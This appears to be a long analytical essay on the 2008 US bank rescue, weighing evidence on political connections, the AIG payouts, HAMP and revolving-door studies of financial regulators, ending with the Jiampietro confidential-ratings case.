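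The same firms saw no unusual gains when the government rescued Bear Stearns or AIG, or when Congress passed TARP. Connections to Paul Volcker and Sheila Bair, two other candidates for Treasury secretary, brought no gain in November. Lawrence Summers, another candidate, knew so many of the same firms as Geithner that their effects are hard to separate. Goldman's shares fell 2.0 percent the day Bush nominated Paulson in 2006, while the market fell 1.6 percent. Goldman is only one firm, but its lack of a gain fits the idea that connections are worth more in a crisis.

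Acemoglu and colleagues rejected corruption as an explanation and called Geithner an honest public servant. They thought investors expected him to seek advice from people he already knew and hire some of them, because he would have to make large decisions quickly and with little oversight. In a summary for VoxEU, they wrote that the study did not suggest anything inappropriate or illegal, and that researchers still needed to find out which firms had received what advantage.

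Share prices reflect what investors expect, and investors can be wrong. Citigroup was Geithner's closest connection, but its ordinary shares fell when the government announced another rescue in February 2009, presumably because investors had hoped for more. Bank of America, PNC and Wells Fargo also had access to the government and, like Citigroup, negotiated over their stress test results. The Wall Street Journal reported that the Federal Reserve reduced its estimates of the capital shortfalls after two weeks of bargaining.

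### Doubts about the 12 percent

During the days studied, the market rose more than 6 percent on both the Friday and the Monday and fell 8.4 percent on 1 December. When the market moves this much, a small error in β can produce a large false gain. If the bank in the example above really had a β of 1.8 during the panic, its shares should have risen 11.7 percent on the Monday, and its abnormal return was only 3.3 percent.

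Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025), in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*, found that the connected firms had an average β of 1.43, against 0.83 for unconnected financial firms. On the Monday alone, that gap would have made connected firms do about 3.9 percentage points better even if investors had placed no value on ties to Geithner. The original study did adjust for β, but they argue that its comparison firms still differed too much from the connected ones. When they built new synthetic twins from financial firms, the estimated gains were well below those from a simple comparison, though they remained significant for firms with calendar meetings. When they built the twins from companies of any kind on the main American stock exchanges, the gains almost disappeared for all three kinds of connection.

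The larger pool makes it easier to find companies that respond to the market in the same way. But a comparison group made partly of manufacturers and shops may not reflect news that affects only banks, and there was a lot of such news in the week of Citigroup's rescue.

Other re-analyses are more favorable to the original finding. *Distributional Counterfactual Analysis in High-Dimensional Setup* (2022) puts the median gain for connected firms at about 3 percent on the first day, 1 percent on the second and less than 0.3 percent a day after that. Liu (2026), in *Bayesian Propensity Score-Augmented Latent Factor Models for Causal Inference*, studied 536 firms, 53 of them connected, using a method that accounts for how likely each firm was to have a tie to Geithner. The results mostly resembled those of an older model, but the gain on the day of the leak was no longer distinguishable from zero.

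Investors may well have bid up the shares of some connected firms for a day or two, but the 12 percent figure varies too much with the choice of comparison firms to measure what a connection at the Treasury was worth.

### Which banks got the money

Duchin and Sosyura (2011), in *The Politics of Government Investment*, studied the government's decisions rather than investors' expectations. The government did not publish the names of banks that applied to the CPP, so Duchin and Sosyura identified them by reading company filings and telephoning banks. Their sample had 529 listed firms, excluding the giant banks that joined on the first day. The government approved 337 of the 424 firms that applied.

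They then compared banks of similar size and financial health. The table gives the estimated effect of each kind of connection on a bank's chance of approval. A standard deviation measures how much banks typically differ from one another.

| Connection | Change in chance of approval |
|---|---|
| A director who had worked at the Treasury or a bank regulator | +9.1 percentage points |
| Headquarters in the district of a House member on a key finance subcommittee | +6.3 points |
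| Lobbying higher by one standard deviation, for the bank's size | +7.6 points |
| Campaign contributions to subcommittee members higher by one standard deviation, for the bank's size | +5.0 points |

Well-connected banks might also have been better banks in some way that Duchin and Sosyura could not see. To check, they looked at connections that should not have helped, such as directors' ties that had ended before the programme began, lobbying of unrelated agencies and contributions to candidates who lost. None had a reliable effect.

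After the investments, shares of the best-connected 25% of recipients returned 1.4 percentage points less per quarter, relative to the market, than those of the least-connected 25%, although the two groups had performed similarly before. This suggests that connections did not help taxpayers by giving officials better information about which banks were sound. Duchin and Sosyura concluded that influence had made the investments less efficient, but acknowledged that they could not measure benefits such as saved jobs or financial stability. They also had to estimate the banks' health from public accounts, because the supervisors' ratings were confidential.

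One example is OneUnited, a small Boston bank with depleted capital. Representative Barney Frank of Massachusetts, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, acknowledged that he put a provision into the TARP law to help the bank and recommended that regulators consider it. The bank received $12 million in December 2008 and missed every dividend payment to the Treasury over the next two years.

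Vukovic (2021), in *The politics of bailouts*, objected that earlier studies had not proved that connections caused the better treatment, since risky banks might both lobby more and need more help. He used close elections in November 2008 as a natural experiment, because luck largely decides who wins them. Banks connected to a politician who narrowly won received about 13 percent more TARP money on average than banks connected to one who narrowly lost. But nine large banks had accepted $125 billion three weeks before the election, so the result could not have influenced the biggest investments. Vukovic also noted that individual members of Congress had little say over the allocation, and did not claim that anyone broke the law.

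Li (2013) also found that political and regulatory connections raised a bank's chance of receiving TARP funds, but concluded that the money still led banks to lend significantly more.

Together these studies provide good evidence that some banks received favourable treatment. But they mostly measure banks' influence through Congress and through former officials who had gone to work for banks, whereas Paulson's recruits had moved from banks into government. None of the studies tests whether a bank did better because one of its former employees was at the Treasury.

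### Full payment for AIG's banks

The AIG rescue is more relevant to that question, because Goldman was among the main beneficiaries and Jester was working on it. AIG had insured banks against losses on complex mortgage securities. As the securities lost value, it had to give the banks more and more cash as collateral. By the autumn of 2008, AIG had drawn about $61 billion of its original $85 billion credit line from the New York Fed, according to the House Oversight Committee.

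In November the New York Fed decided to end these insurance contracts. Maiden Lane III, one of the companies BlackRock managed for the New York Fed, bought the insured securities at roughly their market value, and the banks kept the collateral they already had. Together, the two amounts equaled the securities' full face value, as figures in the blog post *Audit* (2009) show for three of the banks.

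| Bank | From Maiden Lane III (billions) | Collateral kept (billions) | Total (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Société Générale | $6.9 | $9.6 | $16.5 |
| Goldman Sachs | $5.6 | $8.4 | $14.0 |
| Merrill Lynch | $3.1 | $3.1 | $6.2 |

Goldman's total differs from the usually quoted figure of nearly $13 billion because that figure leaves out collateral AIG paid before the rescue and includes money Goldman received under other contracts.

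Neil Barofsky, a former federal prosecutor, was TARP's special inspector general. His office, SIGTARP, investigated the payments to AIG's counterparties, the banks on the other side of its financial contracts, in *Factors Affecting Efforts to Limit Payments to AIG Counterparties* (2009).

The New York Fed had considered two other structures. In one, the banks would have lent part of the purchase price and so shared the risk of later losses, but officials thought this would take too long to negotiate. In the other, a new company would have guaranteed AIG's contracts without buying the securities, but officials doubted that the Fed could legally provide the guarantee.

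Officials also tried to get a discount from the banks, taking over negotiations that AIG had already begun. The New York Fed called eight of the largest banks and gave up after two days, according to Bloomberg's *Fed ‘Severely Limited’ Savings on AIG, Watchdog Says* (2009). The Swiss bank UBS was willing to take 2 percent less if the others did the same, which would have saved about $1.2 billion on the full $62.1 billion of contracts. The other banks refused, and the French regulator said its banks could not legally accept less while AIG was still solvent.

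A bank has little reason to accept 98 cents on the dollar when it expects to get 100. The New York Fed had decided not to threaten an AIG bankruptcy or use its power as a supervisor to pressure the banks. It also insisted on treating them all alike, so one refusal was enough to prevent a deal. Barofsky concluded that this strategy "offered little opportunity for success" (Calculated Risk 2009, *TARP Watchdog*). Even Geithner, who then ran the New York Fed, acknowledged that it was unlikely to work.

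The Federal Reserve rejected the criticism, according to Central Banking's *Fed counters criticisms of AIG rescue*. The New York Fed argued that the rating agencies were about to downgrade AIG again, which "would have been catastrophic" and would probably have bankrupted the company. The New York Fed could hardly threaten a bankruptcy it had just spent tens of billions of dollars to prevent, and it thought it improper for a supervisor to force banks to give up money they were legally owed.

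This is a good defence of not threatening bankruptcy, but a poor one of giving up after two days. Several of the banks depended on government support that autumn, and Goldman had just received $10 billion from the Treasury. Officials could have publicly asked the banks' chief executives for a small voluntary discount without threatening anyone. The banks might still have refused, and Goldman maintained that it would have lost little even if AIG had failed.

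The payments are weak evidence that officials favoured Goldman in particular, since Société Générale got more and the New York Fed paid every bank in full on the same principle. The audit better supports the claim about outlook, because officials treated the banks' contracts as nearly untouchable. But they were not soft on every financial firm. Relying on Wall Street's expertise made the first AIG loan too harsh on the company. Its high interest rate came from a private bank's proposed terms, and ITIJ's *AIG bailout criticised* reports the auditors' view that the terms did too little for AIG's long-term need for cash.

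### Relief for homeowners

Barofsky also thought the government's main mortgage programme revealed its priorities. The Obama administration announced the Home Affordable Modification Program (HAMP) in early 2009 and said it would help three to four million homeowners avoid foreclosure by reducing their monthly payments.

Suppose a family earned $5,000 a month and owed $2,000 a month on its mortgage, or 40 percent of its income. HAMP aimed to cut the payment to 31 percent of income, or $1,550. The lender bore the full cost of the first $100, which brought the payment down to 38 percent, and split the remaining $350 with the Treasury. The Treasury also paid the servicer, the company that collects mortgage payments, for each loan it successfully modified. The big banks owned the largest servicers, which could choose not to join.

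Homeowners first had to complete a trial period, and many lost their help during the trial or later, often after servicers mislaid their documents. In 2010 Barofsky criticised the Treasury for counting offers of trial modifications towards its goal of three to four million. In 2011 he wrote in The New York Times that there were about 540,000 permanent modifications, while more than 800,000 modifications had failed. The programme produced about 1.7 million permanent modifications over its life.

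In his 2012 book *Bailout*, Barofsky describes a meeting at which Geithner said that the banks could handle ten million foreclosures over time, and that HAMP would help "foam the runway" for them. Barofsky understood him to mean that the programme was meant to spread out the banks' losses. If Geithner did mean this, the remark is unusually direct evidence that he put banks first. But slowing foreclosures also supports house prices and gives families time to find work, so an official could have had all three aims.

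The Treasury replied that it paid only for modifications that lasted, which protected taxpayers when one failed. It said many applicants did not qualify or could not have kept their homes even with lower payments. It also argued that HAMP had set a standard that lenders followed when they modified millions of other loans on their own.

Officials had alternatives. In November 2008 the FDIC, then led by Sheila Bair, proposed spending about $24 billion to share lenders' losses on modified loans that later defaulted, and estimated that this would prevent 1.5 million foreclosures. Paulson's Treasury did not adopt it. Its economists reasonably objected that lenders might modify loans carelessly because they would be paid when modifications failed. Another proposal would have let bankruptcy judges reduce what homeowners owed, at the lenders' expense. Obama supported it, but the Senate voted it down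 in April 2009.

The Treasury's priorities are easier to see in how quickly it acted and where it put its staff. It agreed to invest in nine banks within two weeks of the rescue law. The following June, its homeownership office still had far fewer staff than its investment office, although rewriting millions of mortgages is harder than buying shares from nine banks and should have needed more people.

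### Cultural capture

Simon Johnson, who co-wrote the Geithner study, was chief economist of the International Monetary Fund until the summer of 2008. In *The Quiet Coup*, published in The Atlantic in May 2009, he compared the United States with the developing countries that the fund had rescued. In many of those countries, a small group of business leaders had borrowed recklessly, and the government then protected them at everyone else's expense. Johnson argued that finance had become such a group in America. Financial firms never earned more than 16 percent of domestic corporate profits between 1973 and 1985, but their share reached 41 percent in the decade before the crisis.

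In Johnson's account, bankers could influence policy without bribes because many moved between Wall Street and Washington, and people in both places had come to believe that large, lightly regulated banks were good for the country. He wanted the government to take over the insolvent banks, remove their managers and sell the banks in smaller pieces.

James Kwak, a law professor and another co-author of the Geithner study, later explained how such beliefs might spread. His 2014 book chapter, *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argued that regulators are more likely to accept an argument from people they see as similar to themselves, people of higher status, and people they know socially. A regulator who went to the same university as a banker, admires his success and sees him at charity dinners may find his arguments more persuasive than a consumer advocate's, even if the regulator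 is completely honest and never wants a job at the bank.

Barofsky saw this in the Public-Private Investment Program, the Treasury's 2009 plan to help private investors buy troubled securities. The government lent investors part of the money, and if the securities lost value, they could lose only their own stake. He wrote that the programme "had been designed by Wall Street, for Wall Street", and named BlackRock and two other investment firms as its designers. It makes sense to ask firms that manage such securities, because they know what would persuade them to buy, but they are also likely to recommend a subsidy for buyers.

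Cultural capture is hard to prove, since a regulator may agree with a banker simply because the banker is right. The theory also doesn't explain the best-known result of Johnson and Kwak's own statistical work. They and their co-authors compared connected firms with unconnected firms of similar size, and noted that a general belief in big banks would have helped all big banks, connected or not. They therefore preferred the explanation that Geithner would rely on people he knew.

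Defenders of the rescue reply that any competent government would have saved the banks. Lehman's bankruptcy had shown how much damage one bank's failure could do. European governments announced plans to put capital into their banks at about the same time as the Treasury, and Britain did so under politicians who had not been bankers. This is strong evidence that the decision to rescue banks did not depend on Goldman alumni.

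The British comparison is weaker evidence about the terms. Britain charged Royal Bank of Scotland 12 percent on the preferred shares it bought, compared with the Treasury's 5 percent, and the bank's chief executive lost his job. But Britain was dealing with a few of its weakest banks, while the Treasury also wanted strong ones to take part. The British terms show that a government could demand more from a desperate bank, but not that healthy American banks would have accepted them.

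Geithner's approach also turned out better than Johnson's diagnosis implied. After the 2009 stress test, nearly all the banks that needed capital raised it without new government money, and the government never had to take over a giant bank and break it up. Investors were more willing to buy the banks' shares because the government had promised to provide capital if they did not, so the banks' recovery still depended partly on public support.

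### Officials without Wall Street careers

Geithner and Bernanke supported most of the rescues that Paulson, the former head of Goldman, supported, though neither came from Wall Street. Geithner had never worked for a bank and had spent most of his career at the Treasury, the International Monetary Fund and the New York Fed. Bernanke was an academic. If Wall Street experience explained officials' generosity to banks, the two should have made different choices from Paulson.

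Geithner's years at the New York Fed may have influenced him as much as a job at a bank would have. He met bankers constantly, and JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, sat on the New York Fed's board. A rule against hiring former bankers would not have kept Geithner out of the Treasury.

Bair disagreed with Geithner more often. She was a lawyer who had worked in the Senate, at the Treasury and for the New York Stock Exchange, but not at a bank. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, she wanted a narrower government guarantee of bank debt in October 2008. Geithner wanted Citigroup to buy the failing Wachovia, while Bair came to support Wells Fargo, which did not need the FDIC's help. In February 2009 Geithner first proposed splitting Citigroup into a good bank and a bad bank. Bair objected that the FDIC would take the losses and Citigroup's private investors would keep the gains.

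Bair's background may explain some of this, but her job does too. The FDIC's insurance fund would have had to pay for several of the plans she opposed, whereas Geithner was responsible for the stability of the whole system. Paulson and Geithner also had to bargain with her, because the government couldn't use the FDIC's money for an exceptional rescue without the agency's consent.

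## Where the recruits went afterwards and what revolving-door studies show

Several outsiders who worked on the rescue later took jobs with financial firms, but others stayed in government or went back to universities. Economists disagree about whether the hope of a private job makes officials lenient. SEC lawyers who left for the law firms that most often defend clients against the SEC had been tougher than their colleagues. But agencies whose staff keep their own pay low to protect their chances of a private job impose fewer rules. Most of these studies follow career regulators, so they are only indirect evidence about people hired for a few months in an emergency.

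### Ten recruits and their next jobs

The table lists ten people from outside the career civil service who worked on the rescue or on repairing the regulators afterwards, and whose next job and start date are well documented.

| Person | Crisis role | Next job | Started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Kashkari | First head of TARP | PIMCO, an investment manager | December 2009 |
| Kendrick Wilson | Unpaid adviser to Paulson | Vice chairman of BlackRock | 2010 |
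| Edward Forst | Helped to set up OFS | Harvard University, where he already worked | 2008 |
| Herbert Allison | Kashkari's successor at TARP | Led a review of federal energy loans for the White House | 2011 |
| Timothy Massad | TARP's chief counsel, later its head | Chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission | June 2014 |
| Ron Bloom | Adviser on the car companies | Obama's counsellor on manufacturing | September 2009 |
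| Jim Millstein | The Treasury's chief restructuring officer | Founded a financial advisory firm | 2011 |
| Robert Khuzami | Head of SEC enforcement from 2009 | Kirkland & Ellis, a law firm | 2013 |
| Henry Hu | Head of the SEC's new risk division | University of Texas | January 2011 |
| Joseph Jiampietro | Senior adviser to the FDIC's chairman | Goldman Sachs | February 2011 |

For their next jobs, five of the ten went to financial firms or to a law firm that represents them, and five went to government work or a university. Two of the second group later joined financial firms. Forst rejoined Goldman in 2009, and Bloom became a banker at Lazard, so at least seven of the ten eventually worked for the industry or its lawyers.

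The table leaves out Jester, Shafran, Lambright, Alix and Storch, whose next jobs are less well documented. It also leaves out Sachs and Rattner, who both went back to finance but whose starting dates are uncertain. A fuller list would probably show a larger share of recruits going into finance.

Some recruits also stayed in government or returned to it. Massad, a former partner at the Wall Street law firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore, joined the Treasury in 2009, stayed to sell most of TARP's investments, and then ran the agency that regulates derivatives until January 2017. Kashkari left PIMCO in 2013, ran unsuccessfully for governor of California, and became president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in January 2016. Weeks later, despite his years at Goldman and PIMCO, he called for Congress to consider breaking up the largest banks.

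BlackRock had earned large fees from the rescue, which makes Wilson's move there look worse. But the New York Fed chose the firm for the Maiden Lane work, and Wilson worked for the Treasury.

These senior people were also not typical of everyone who worked on the rescue. Most OFS staff came from elsewhere in government. *Foot Out the Door* covers a much larger group, more than 15,000 senior officials and political appointees of the Bush and Obama administrations. It identifies 692 who became lobbyists, about 6.5 percent of those who left. Lobbying is only one of the jobs they could take, so the share who went to work for regulated firms in any role must have been higher.

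Asaf Eckstein, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and two students there studied company leaders instead, in *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025). They found that 495 of the 6,430 directors and executive officers of S&P 500 companies had worked in government before taking their current jobs. Of those, 65 came from the Federal Reserve, 21 from the Treasury and 13 from the SEC. Only 128 of the 495 had moved to a company in the sector they had dealt with as officials. More than a third had started at the company within two years of leaving government.

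### Leniency or reputation

Critics of the revolving door usually worry that an official will go easy on a firm in exchange for a later job there. Economists call this the quid pro quo or rent-seeking theory. The two sides need not discuss the exchange, because officials can see whom firms have hired in the past and infer what is rewarded, as De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) point out in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*. An unspoken deal leaves no record, so ordinary anti-corruption rules do not catch it.

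Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *A Regulator's Career Option*, adds a reason for such an official to tolerate risk. If the private job would pay partly in shares, the chance to take it resembles a stock option:

*value of leaving = the larger of (α × firm's value − K) and zero*

Here α is the share of the firm's value that the official would receive, and K is the government pay given up. If α is 0.05 percent, K is $400,000 and the firm is worth $1 billion, the official would gain $100,000 by leaving. If the firm then takes more risk, it might be equally likely to be worth $600 million or $1.4 billion. The official would gain $300,000 by leaving in the good case, and would stay in government and lose nothing in the bad case. The official's average gain therefore rises to $150,000, although the firm's average value has not changed. This gives the official a personal financial reason to let the firm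 take more risk. This is a theoretical model, and Charles-Cadogan does not claim to have measured how officials behave.

Under the rival theory, which economists call the human capital or "schooling" theory, a law firm that defends banks may pay most for someone who knows the rules thoroughly and has beaten good lawyers in court. An ambitious regulator would then work hard and enforce the rules aggressively, because leniency would make them look weak. The harm to the public is less obvious here, but officials who profit from understanding complicated rules have a reason to make them more complicated.

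Each theory could be true for some jobs. A firm wants a lobbyist who has friends in the agency and a chief risk officer who can find problems.

### Bank regulators, SEC lawyers and the firms that hire them

For *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), Lucca, Seru and Trebbi collected the online CVs of 34,064 people who had worked for the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the OCC, the savings-bank supervisor or a state banking regulator. They tracked moves between these agencies and the private sector over about 25 years and compared them with how often each regulator took severe action against banks in each state.

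Lucca and colleagues found that more regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was strict. If banks rewarded leniency, fewer should have left at those times. Even more people joined the regulators during these periods, as the schooling theory predicts, since they are a good time to learn the rules. The pattern held in comparisons between states in the same year, so the national economy cannot explain all of it.

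But this test follows whole groups of workers, so it cannot show whether a particular examiner went easy on a particular bank. The researchers called the evidence "admittedly naïve to some extent". The sample includes only people who posted a CV. Lucca also worked for the New York Fed, one of the regulators in the study.

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, could match officials to decisions. They identified 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007, and looked up where the lawyers went next. By the end of the study 196 were still at the SEC, 37 had left for other employers, and the remaining 31 percent had joined private law firms.

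They measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive. Lawyers who later joined private firms in general won larger damages but were no different on the other two measures. The results were clearest for lawyers who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC, which suggests that the firms with the most to gain from lenient SEC lawyers hired tough ones. Compared with lawyers who joined a typical firm, those who joined a firm more specialised in this defence work than three-quarters of the others had won 28 percent higher damages. Their cases were also 6.8 percent more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4 percent more likely to involve charges against the chief executive.

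On some measures, though, enforcement was weaker when lawyers who later left for specialist firms were based in Washington, close to the SEC's leaders, or when they joined firms with many SEC alumni. These lawyers' contacts would be the most valuable.

The study also covers only what happens after the SEC files a case. An official could help a future employer more quietly by never bringing one. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight (POGO) told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC employees long before investigations reached litigation. Khuzami defended the revolving door by citing an academic study of SEC lawyers' careers, according to POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*. POGO replied that statistics might miss subtler effects. That objection is fair when applied to Khuzami's own job, because the head of enforcement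 influences which cases the agency brings, and deHaan and colleagues studied only trial lawyers.

*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) examines what financial firms get when they hire former regulators. It covers executives from 2001 to 2015 who had worked for the Federal Reserve, the SEC, the FDIC and other financial regulators. Of the 994 listed firms, 31 percent had at least one former regulator among their directors or senior executives. When a firm announced that it had hired one, its shares rose 0.6 percent on average, relative to its industry. For a bank worth $10 billion, that is a gain of $60 million, far more than the bank would pay the new hire.

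Investors might pay that much for influence or for competence. The study's findings fit competence better, because firms became less risky in the quarter after the hire and did more to manage their risks, especially when the recruit came from an agency that directly monitors banks' safety. A firm that wanted regulators to tolerate more risk would be unlikely to behave this way. However, a board that has already decided to be more careful may hire a former examiner as part of that plan, in which case the examiner did not cause the change.

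### Evidence about people who arrive from industry

All three studies mainly follow regulators leaving government. The crisis recruits had usually come from industry and could expect to go back, so a study of people entering government from industry would be more relevant to them.

deHaan and colleagues included a small one. In data on 195 combinations of lawyers and cases, they compared lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms with those who had not, and found no systematic difference in how toughly they enforced the law. This is mildly encouraging, but a lawyer who changes sides and handles one lawsuit has much less power than an adviser designing a rescue.

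By contrast, a European study by Colonnello and co-authors, as summarised by Charles-Cadogan, found that having former financial executives on bank supervisors' boards was associated with higher bank valuations, faster bank growth and lower capital. The study covers the period before the euro area centralised bank supervision. Investors may have expected these boards to be lenient, although countries with fast-growing banks may also have been more inclined to appoint bankers.

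*Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) examined the people closest in seniority to the crisis recruits, the heads of 50 federal agencies that issued fines between 2000 and 2022. It counted agency heads as revolving-door cases only if they had worked in the private sector for more than six months both before and after running the agency. These regulators issued more rules, and more complicated ones, and enforced them more strictly than other agency heads. The researchers concluded that active regulators were building a reputation that private employers would later value.

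The result for agency heads may not apply to someone in Jester's position. An agency head can impress future employers by writing a major rule, but an adviser in a rescue spends money and negotiates with firms, and a generous deal may please a future employer more than a strict one. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, had already judged the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive. They were concerned that the SEC's division heads may bring the industry's outlook with them.

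### What former officials may not do

The main law on leaving government, 18 U.S.C. § 207, limits how former officials may deal with the government on behalf of a regulated firm, but does not forbid them to work for one. As PolicyRisk's *Executive Branch Post-Employment Restrictions* (2026) explains, the limits range from a lifetime ban on specific matters that the official personally handled to a one-year "cooling-off period" for senior officials. Obama's ethics pledge added limits for his political appointees.

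Suppose a senior political appointee negotiates the Treasury's investment in a bank. She leaves on 30 June 2010 and starts work at an investment bank the next day.

| Period | What she may not do |
|---|---|
| From the first job talks to 30 June 2010 | Work on government matters that affect her future employer's finances |
| 1 July 2010 to 30 June 2011 | Contact the Treasury for her employer or a client to seek official action on any matter |
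| 1 July 2011 to 30 June 2012 | The same, because Obama's pledge doubles the one-year ban |
| 1 July 2010 to 30 June 2012 | Contact any agency for others about a specific case that was under her responsibility in her last year, even if she did not work on it |
| 1 July 2010 to 20 January 2017 | Lobby the Obama administration's political appointees |
| For life | Represent anyone to the government about the investment she negotiated |

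But on her first day at the investment bank, she can tell her colleagues how Treasury officials think, whom to call and what to say, as long as she does not reveal confidential information. Khuzami faced the one-year ban when he joined Kirkland & Ellis, but POGO noted that he could still give this sort of advice behind the scenes.

Several crisis recruits faced lighter restrictions, or none, after they left. Section 207 applies to former officers and employees, so it did not cover contractors such as Jester and Wilson. The one-year ban also exempts special government employees who served fewer than 60 days in their last year. Paulson's appointees who left with him never signed Obama's pledge. People who came for a few weeks in autumn 2008, when the largest decisions were made, were therefore among the least restricted.

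A president can also cancel the pledge his appointees signed. According to Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors*, Donald Trump's 2017 pledge broadened the limits on what officials could do after leaving. He cancelled it as he left office in January 2021, which released his appointees from their promises when they needed new jobs.

### Officials who turn down a pay rise

The one-year ban on contacting a former agency applies to most officials only if their basic pay reaches 86.5 percent of a deputy secretary's, a cutoff of $172,400 in 2021. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) uses this cutoff to infer what officials want while they are still in government. An official who wants a private-sector job might refuse a promotion from $171,000 to $174,000 because the extra $3,000 would trigger the ban, while one who doesn't has no reason to stay below the cutoff.

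Kalmenovitz and colleagues obtained payroll data on 22 million federal employees from 2004 to 2021 and found unusually many people just below the cutoff in 33 agencies, including the SEC and the FDIC. They estimated that 49 percent of staff in those agencies responded to the incentive and gave up an average of $6,400 a year, or 7.4 percent of pay. The size of the effect is less certain than its existence, since in a draft from three months earlier they had put the share at 31 percent and the sacrifice at $11,000.

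The SEC is a good check because an exemption covered its staff until 2013, though evidently not division directors such as Khuzami, and pay began to cluster below the cutoff only after the exemption ended. In *Sorting for K Street*, Wirsching found the same behaviour among congressional staff, who have a separate pay cutoff.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues then asked whether these officials were more lenient. Agencies with clustering had on average 8.9 fewer rules, and their rules required less paperwork. This is weak evidence of leniency, because the agencies differ in many other ways and a short rule may be a good one. The evidence from inside the SEC is stronger. When the one-year ban began to apply there, lawyers paid above the cutoff had worse job prospects than colleagues below it, and they brought more enforcement actions. Losing some outside job options seems to have made them tougher.

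That appears to contradict deHaan and colleagues, who also studied SEC lawyers. Both results could be true if lawyers who want private jobs bring fewer cases but fight hard in those, where other lawyers can see their skill. Neither study tests this explanation. If it is right, an agency cannot judge its staff's independence from their performance in court alone.

Studies of the hiring firms also suggest that timing matters. In Charles-Cadogan's summary of the recent literature, Katic and Kim (2024) found that firms which hired regulators got better regulatory outcomes mainly just before the regulators moved. Emery and Faccio (2025), in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, found that companies were more likely to win government contracts after they appointed recent former regulators, and that some of those contracts later became more expensive. An agency may therefore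 learn more by watching officials' decisions in their last months than by only restricting their telephone calls after they leave.

### Longer bans and fewer volunteers

Sheila Bair of the FDIC proposed the strictest rule, a lifetime ban on regulators working for financial institutions they had regulated, as PBS reported. In 2014 she joined the board of the Spanish bank Santander.

A longer ban lowers the reward for leniency, but it also makes government work less attractive. Kalmenovitz and colleagues used their results to simulate this tradeoff.

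| Change to the one-year ban | Leniency | People willing to work in government |
|---|---|---|
| Extend it to two years | −0.5% | −0.13% |
| Abolish it | +1.7% | +0.2% |

Both effects of extending the ban are tiny. Officials near the cutoff can already avoid the ban by keeping their pay below it, and a stricter rule would give them more reason to do so. The researchers thought better supervision inside the agencies might achieve more.

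The simulation describes ordinary federal employees, however, not emergency recruits. For someone who will serve for 20 years, a two-year ban is a small part of a career. Wilson agreed to serve for about five months, so a two-year ban would have lasted almost five times as long as the job. A banker who makes a living by talking to regulators might reasonably refuse the job on those terms, while a restructuring specialist who rarely deals with the Treasury would lose much less.

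Regulators also have trouble keeping people in normal times. Lucca and colleagues found that 88 percent of those who started in bank regulation in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64 percent of those who started two decades later. The best educated left soonest. According to Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*, the researchers warned that limits on moving between regulators and banks could make such people harder to attract and keep. De Chiara and Schwarz add that regulators may accept lower pay because they expect a private job later, so a government that bars such moves may have to pay more.

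A ban limited to the firms and deals that short-term recruits handled would probably deter fewer volunteers than a ban on all contact with the agency. A banker who had set the terms of Goldman's rescue could not work on Goldman's dealings with the government afterwards, but could still advise a regional bank. The narrower ban would not help much with people like Paulson's closest advisers, who worked on nearly every large bank at once. For them, the government would have to choose between imposing a broad ban, perhaps with pay during the waiting period, and accepting the risk that critics describe.

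### Joseph Jiampietro and the leaked bank ratings

Joseph Jiampietro had worked in financial law and investment banking for more than a decade before he joined the FDIC in 2009. As a senior adviser to Bair, he helped to deal with failed banks. In February 2011 he became a managing director in Goldman's financial institutions group, which Wilson had once run, and advised banks on regulation and mergers.

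In July 2014 the group hired Rohit Bansal, a former bank examiner at the New York Fed, to work for Jiampietro. Bansal had led the examination of a bank that was one of Jiampietro's important clients. A cooling-off rule barred him from accepting pay from that bank as an employee or consultant for a year, but it did not bar him from working for Goldman, the bank's adviser. Goldman's outside lawyers decided that he could work on the bank's affairs there, and Jiampietro put him on a call about the bank on his first day.

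OFIA's *Order Regarding Cross Motions for Summary Disposition* (2021), by a judge in the office that hears bank regulators' cases, describes what happened next. On 18 August Bansal emailed Jiampietro part of the Federal Reserve's unpublished method for examining how banks manage risk, called it "highly confidential" and asked him not to distribute it. Jiampietro replied that he would not. Three days later, some of the material went into a presentation to another client.

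On 23 September, after dinner with former colleagues from the New York Fed, Bansal sent word to Jiampietro that regulators would not raise their confidential rating of the client bank's management. A poor rating could block a merger. The two men spoke by telephone until 10:50 p.m. Within a minute, Jiampietro called the bank's chief financial officer, and they talked for an hour. Jiampietro said he had not passed on the rating, but the judge did not find that credible. The next day he told colleagues at Goldman about the rating.

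Three days after the dinner, Bansal circulated another confidential document during a conference call, and Goldman began an investigation. It dismissed both men on 3 October. In 2015 Goldman paid New York State's financial regulator $50 million, and the Federal Reserve barred Bansal from banking. Goldman paid another $36.3 million in August 2016, when the Federal Reserve Board (2016) also began proceedings to bar Jiampietro from the industry and fine him $337,500.

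His lawyer told Fortune (2016) that he had never asked anyone for confidential supervisory information or used it for anyone's benefit. The lawyer also argued that Goldman had never trained him to recognise such information and that colleagues received it routinely. The claim about training is hard to accept for the bank rating, since he knew from the FDIC that ratings were secret. The claim about colleagues has more support, because Goldman admitted failures in its policies when it settled with New York.

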